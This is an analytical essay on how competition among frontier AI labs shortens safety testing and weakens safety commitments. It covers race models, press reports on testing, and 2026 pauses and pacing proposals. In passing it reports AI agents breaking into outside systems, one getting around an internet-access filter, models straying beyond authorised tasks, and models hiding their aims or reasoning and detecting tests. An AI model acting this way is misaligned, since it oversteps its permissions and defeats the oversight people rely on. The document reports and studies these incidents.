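A lab that wants to launch a week earlier has to shorten some part of its work, and safety testing is easy to shorten because it comes near the end. Before a release, staff and outside experts check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives people or ignores their instructions. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and, according to press reports, about a week testing GPT-4o fourteen months later. Ten years before GPT-4 came out, three researchers at Oxford had described how competition could weaken safety in this way.

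### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

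The number µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is 10, a team gains little by giving up its single point of safety. If µ is 0.5, a careless beginner can beat a careful expert.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

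Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

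*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's skill. The most skilled team always wins, but it may have to cut its safety to stay ahead. Say *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.6. That would be worth almost 0.6 to the runner-up, compared with 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) if it let the leader win, so it would compete. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6. The runner-up would then have to go down to 0.3 to win, and winning would be worth only 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a closer race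 is more dangerous.

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas, and from a third one for teams that know only their own skill.

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Skill µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
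| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The risk here rises with more teams and more hostility between them, and falls when skill matters more, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking chances, and one that knows it is only just ahead could lose its lead by being careful.

The risk is never highest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own, but either of the other two cases can be the riskiest. With two teams, µ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own skill and 42% if they know everyone's. Adding competitors can slightly lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

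Frontier labs look most like the teams in the last column, because they can try each other's released models and compare scores, and most leads are short. But the percentages can't be applied to real labs, because nobody knows how to measure a lab's skill and its precautions on the same scale.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, precautions always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that a system often has to be safe in some ways to work at all, and one of them proposed adding a government regulator. The race in the model also has a single prize and a single winner, like the research races that economists study. Real labs keep releasing AI models, and they can repair one after release if they keep it on their own servers.

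Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as many rounds, in which taking precautions uses extra resources and slows a developer down. For example, a careless developer that works 1.25 times as fast would finish 100 rounds while a careful one finishes 80. In this model, the risk of disaster falls on the careless developer itself and grows with the share of rounds in which it skips precautions. Developers therefore have more reason to be careful than they would if the harm fell on others.

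*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. According to its summary, the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. The result on hidden capabilities is nearly the reverse of the earlier finding on information, probably because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so news of a close rival can only add pressure. In a race that continues, a firm may be willing to hold back if it can see the other doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues had also warned that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust each other.

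*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of risk. People turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. We can't infer from a simple game how a company with lawyers and a safety team behaves, but the result suggests watching the labs in second and third place at least as closely as the leader.

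Some researchers doubt that racing is in the racer's own interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the usual case for racing overestimates the prize and ignores that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That case treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model with a promise by firms to share any enormous profits, which would reduce what a firm gains by cutting safety to win.

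### From six months to less than a week

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. It spent some of that time improving the model rather than testing it.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its May launch date. One employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them but was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

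That autumn the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the testers had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's conference. It also reported that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. In the system card, the report a lab publishes on a model's capabilities and safeguards, OpenAI rated persuasion as just inside "medium" risk. Its rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model, so it seems OpenAI would have released this one even if testing had lasted longer than a week. But because testing was so short, OpenAI may have understood the model less well than it thought.

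In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days to do tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

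Competition is a plausible cause of shorter safety testing, but more frequent releases would have forced some of the reduction anyway. OpenAI now releases a flagship model about every two months, so if each one needed six months of tests, it would have three in testing at a time. The best score on Epoch AI's index is rising by about 14 points a year, so a lab that matched the best score and then spent six months testing would release its model about 7 points behind the leading rival. The best score barely rose in the year from early 2023, so the same wait would have left a lab only slightly behind.

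### Shorter tests and worse tests

Automation can make a test much faster without making it less reliable. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 conversations. A lab would need about 3,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once. A person running 100 a day would take a month, while a computer could run them all in an afternoon.

But an automated test finds only problems that someone thought to look for and that a program can recognize. Such tests would presumably have missed the capabilities that testers found two months into their work on GPT-4. People needed time to try odd requests, learn how the model responded and build on what they found. Adding computers doesn't shorten this work much.

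Some of the criticism of OpenAI in 2025 was about the quality of its safety tests rather than their length. The *Financial Times* reported that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the two were basically identical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had promised to train special versions of its models to see how much they could help a determined criminal, for example to make a virus spread more easily. He said it had done so only in a limited way, on an older model. A lab that skips this test may underestimate a model's danger however long it spends on other tests. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed method for such tests.

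METR said it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that it expected the model to perform better with more effort from testers. A hurried test of dangerous abilities may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic was still testing under time pressure in 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it said that this pressure had led staff to use the model to fix the software for testing it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests this way. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behavior, received a version of the model less than two weeks before the release. Apollo found nothing egregious, but it declined to give a formal assessment without much more work because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

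The problem Apollo ran into makes testing time more valuable. In a draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that a model may be aware that it is being tested, which significantly limits what the company can learn about the model's safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If so, a lab that spends the same two weeks testing each new model will learn less each time.

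CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned its models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Much of the company's evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its research comes from lagging indicators, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. A lab that relies on such indicators may not learn that a model needed longer testing until the tests are over.

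Companies can give outsiders longer access when they want to. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, but to measure the pace of research, not to decide whether a particular model was ready for release.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after it introduced the model. It published the card for deep research, a tool it may have released early because of DeepSeek, 23 days after launch. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

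Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The company said the first version had been experimental, but anyone could already use it. Critics complained that the card contained very little about safety tests, and 60 British politicians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it made to governments in 2024.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticized the omission, and although both worked for competitors, their own employers had at least published safety reports with most of their leading models. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

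Hendrycks may well be right, since a lab can run its tests on time and write them up late. But until the report comes out, customers have to choose a model without the results, and a lab that must publish on launch day has to finish its tests by then. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to publish a report no later than the release.

SB 53 also requires the largest labs to publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The dispute shows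 a weakness in letting companies write the rules they have to follow.

### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI revised its framework four days after the *Financial Times* article. Under the April 2025 version, it could lower its required safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done so and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

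The reasoning behind this is fairly strong for some dangers. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, another company prevents little harm by refusing to give them. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might act against its users' wishes, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make a company's own model safer.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's may also mean little. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 10 on some scale and the rival's at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. A third lab with the same policy could then drop too, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone.

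Anthropic and Google DeepMind made similar exceptions before OpenAI did. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other labs adopted similar measures.

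Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped a pledge, made in the first version in September 2023, to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, identifies the executive as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, and reports his argument that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others rush ahead.

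*Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition may not hold often, since most leads last only weeks.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relies on published plans and reports instead of a fixed trigger. Anthropic maintains a list of safety goals, publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months, and gives its senior executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every lab should have to do. Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, and says the policy covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of human control.

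thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company credit for admitting the change openly but argues that it broke promises on which people had relied, and so made later agreements between labs harder to trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. The old policy did achieve something, since it got Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own. In a follow-up two days later, thezvi called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

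Anthropic had already loosened a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards with part of that definition missing. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in October 2024 and had said which capabilities would require the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning signs it once promised.

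Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion when it made the pause pledge to $380 billion when it dropped the pledge, but admits that the dates can't prove a connection. Kaplan's own explanation is better evidence that competition mattered, because companies rarely like to say that rivals led them to change their safety policy.

### What Anthropic told investors about the cost

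Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits. This resembles the trade-off in the 2013 model, but it is only a risk warning, and Anthropic did not estimate how large the effect might be.

The filing does contain one example. Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to better protect the model's parameters from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The top score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by a little over one point a month, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, perhaps because Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company.

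Wang and Soni report that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. Doubling that share would take only about 6% of the computing power used for other research. One week may not be typical, but the figure suggests that the cost of computing isn't the reason tests are short. Adding time before a launch is much harder than adding computing power. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

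### Why a careful lab might still do well

Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, which is also what safety requires, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This argument is reasonable when the customer would suffer the harm. A bank that lets a model work in its computer systems cares a great deal whether the model deletes files or leaks records, and it can switch providers. But it has less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a virus.

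Precautions against misuse can drive customers away. Amodei lists Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biology questions among its costly choices, and thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the choices Amodei lists cost the company a good deal.

A safety framework can also give a lab a commercial reason to prepare safeguards early. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it argued that its policy did this, because it would lose customers if unfinished safeguards delayed a new model (TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*). The incentive depends on the company believing it would have to wait, so it weakened once Anthropic could release a model without waiting if a competitor had already done so.

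The consequences of releasing a flawed model probably make labs test more for ordinary failures than they otherwise would. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic told investors it might discover a capability only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also warns of legal liability, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers.

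The threat of financial loss gives a company less reason to guard against the very worst failures, because it can lose at most its whole value. Suppose skipping a test creates a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion would bear only $15 billion of that expected loss. If the test would cost it $20 billion in lost sales, the company does better by skipping it, even though everyone else would want the test. Insurers normally reduce this problem by inspecting businesses and charging careless ones more, but Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

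A lab's reputation also depends partly on its rivals. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives every lab a reason to want strict rules for the others. But a careful lab can't fully protect its own reputation, because some of the harm from a careless lab's accident falls on its rivals.

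Competition for staff may favor safety more reliably. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job.

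## Can competing labs hold models back or slow down?

A lab can hold a model back while its rivals keep releasing theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, with delays of weeks or a few months. Slowing the whole industry is much harder, because each lab would want some assurance that the others were slowing down too. As of early December 2026, the leading labs had no agreement that provided this assurance.

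### What the labs held back in 2026

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April because it thought the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made a public release too dangerous. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by restricting the Mythos models, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's policies.

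The lost sales are hard to estimate. Anthropic took in about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $900 million a week. If a general release would have raised sales by 10% for nine weeks, waiting cost the company roughly $800 million in sales. The true figure may be lower, because by the summer Anthropic was buying extra computing power at short notice and might have struggled to serve many more customers.

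OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

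On 20 September another agent got around a filter meant to limit its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run and soon paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

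OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had presumably resumed at least some testing and use of its best models by 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers got a successor to GPT-6 Astra two to seven weeks later than planned.

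Anthropic had similar problems when four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, according to Freedom Bunker, which cited the company's IPO filing. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause didn't stop it from launching a finished model.

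These incidents gave both companies commercial reasons to pause, because few businesses want to buy an agent that breaks into other people's computers. The pretraining delay that Anthropic mentioned in its IPO filing is a better test of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

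Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the original plan.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so its customers didn't immediately fall behind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he also suggested the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

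### Slower releases without slower progress

A lab that doesn't release a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. It may progress faster than if it had released the model, because chips that would have served customers are free for research and rivals can't train on the model's answers. But the lab gives up revenue that could pay for more chips, and it learns less about how the model performs in ordinary use.

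Elon Musk made much the same point in September, when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's pretraining delay could directly slow the advance of capabilities. Restricting Mythos Preview did not necessarily do so, since Anthropic could keep using the model for its own work.

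By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their labs might have to stop releasing their best models altogether. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

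Some of those people thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the labs and sell narrower products based on them, such as ones for science or mathematics. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. The Hugging Face incident supports the first part of that reply, because unreleased models caused it.

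More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news article, but that number doesn't show what share of the companies' thousands of employees agree. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Even so, the account fits what both labs had already done publicly.

Anthropic has begun to limit internal use as well. It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

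Such a wait slows a lab more the more the new model would speed up its research. If research would go *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the work a lab does during a wait of *D* days would have taken *D*/*r* days with the new model. The wait therefore sets the lab back by *D* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

| New model's research speed compared with the old one's | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
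|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 1.5 times | 5 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

Anthropic's current rule therefore delays it by a week at most, unless a new model more than doubles the speed of research. A 90-day wait would have a much larger effect because, with a new flagship every two months or so, researchers would usually be working with a model at least one generation old. But someone would have to decide which models count as new, because a lab could otherwise improve a model in many small steps and never trigger the wait.

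### Proposals for slowing down together

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the labs could stop themselves.

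In June, Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for limits on the pace of progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage.

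His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same.

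Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about today's dangers from the models of that time. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better reason for a delay than a general wish for caution, but it depends on labs putting more people and chips into safety research during that time.

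In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but expects the rest of pacing to happen across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces an earlier statement in which Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation the company wanted. Jared Kaplan gave a similar reason when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic still delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, so it seems willing to accept short delays alone but not a long slowdown.

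On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier labs. It would require independent tests, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments whenever a lab begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A lab would also need better safeguards before its models could pass certain capability levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he hasn't proposed any specific levels.

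Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might get ahead wouldn't apply to such a pause.

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining scores partly because he wants labs to set common limits based on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Labs would agree not to go below a certain score until they had met a stated safety goal, such as developing a new way to monitor AI behavior. OpenAI's recent model scored about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would raise the typical probability a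 model assigns to the correct next token from about 47% to 50%, so labs would have to measure the scores precisely.

OpenAI's post lists four weaknesses of the measure. Labs test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any particular task people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The biggest problem with a limit on pretraining is probably that models also improve afterward. Such a limit would have missed much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and labs that reached the limit could move their chips to reinforcement learning. Pachocki suggests combining log-perplexity with other measurements, which might help.

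Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that labs' scores aren't directly comparable, PYMNTS reports. Labs could largely fix the comparability problem by using the same test text and tokenizer, as Microsoft did when it compared one of its models with OpenAI's. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

### Why a lab might break an agreement

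Suppose two labs agree to slow down, and each earns $5 billion a quarter while the agreement holds. If one secretly speeds up, it earns $9 billion a quarter until the other finds out. After that, both race and earn $3 billion a quarter each. The cheating lab gains $4 billion for every quarter it goes undetected, then loses $2 billion for every later quarter in which the agreement would have held.

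If the other lab finds out after one quarter, a lab gains from cheating only if the agreement would have ended within the next two quarters anyway. If it can hide the cheating for a year, it gains unless the agreement would have lasted more than two years after that. Quick detection therefore makes an agreement much easier to keep, as Fudenberg and Koh's race model also suggests. The example assumes the other lab can catch up. If a secret head start let one lab automate its research and stay ahead for good, that lab would have little reason to fear the end of the agreement.

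Amodei says evaluators with employee-like access could verify any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but thezvi says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator may also learn things it can't share. For example, Anthropic removed from METR's public report the sort of evidence a rival would want to see before agreeing to keep waiting.

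Written risk assessments are easier to manipulate. thezvi worries that a lab could satisfy the wording of a law without being honest about its models. He notes that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own, and takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for regulators and another to actually use.

### Competition law and the charge of forming a cartel

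American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade, which may include a promise not to build a better product. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested.

Good intentions may not protect AI labs from antitrust law if they agree to delay better models. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 European regulators fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI labs would also limit competition over technology, as the carmakers' did, though its purpose would be to make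 the product safer.

Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He has asked the US government for a waiver that would let labs cooperate until Congress passes a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. A company can generally copy a rival's public promise without breaking competition law, as long as the two haven't arranged it. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators shows that this can work for a fairly cheap measure. It's much less likely to work for a long delay, because the first lab would lose customers while waiting for the others to follow.

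Labs might also profit if they all slowed down, because their existing models would lose value more slowly and they could charge more for them. Zuckerberg has told labs to police themselves without forming a cartel. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that large labs would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that nobody would control the regulator. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI riskier but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company currently in the lead proposes it.

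Amodei's November proposal addresses some of this criticism. It would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up wouldn't need to pay for the same tests. A public agency would set the capability thresholds. He says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. Large labs would still influence the law, and a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to meet its requirements immediately. But a rule that limits new training and leaves labs free to compete on the price of existing models would look much less like a normal cartel.

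### Chinese labs and open-weight models

An American law or agreement wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which have released new open-weight flagship models nearly every month this year. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. That small gap makes a long American pause look risky, though one index doesn't prove that Moonshot can match OpenAI's best unreleased model.

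Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab delayed by six weeks, as Anthropic did, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. If they instead advanced at half their normal speed while Chinese labs did not slow down, a nine-month lead would disappear in 18 months. The lead might last longer in practice, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

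Supporters of pacing answer that the United States can slow China down in other ways. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports, better protect models from theft, and stop rivals from training their models on American ones without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to limit Chinese companies' remote use of data centers. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would advance the frontier very far by itself.

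These restrictions may protect the lead, but they make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. China has little reason to join a slowdown that would keep it in second place. It might have more reason to cooperate on accidents, and the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

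Open-weight models are a problem for domestic rules too, because developers can keep improving copies they have already downloaded. A limit on large training runs would still slow the arrival of stronger base models, which few organizations can afford to train. It would do much less to stop someone from removing an existing model's safeguards.

### What governments have done

In September, President Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really believed frontier AI could end humanity. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump.

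The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Auditors could help labs trust each other, but the accord's main provisions don't require any company to slow down.

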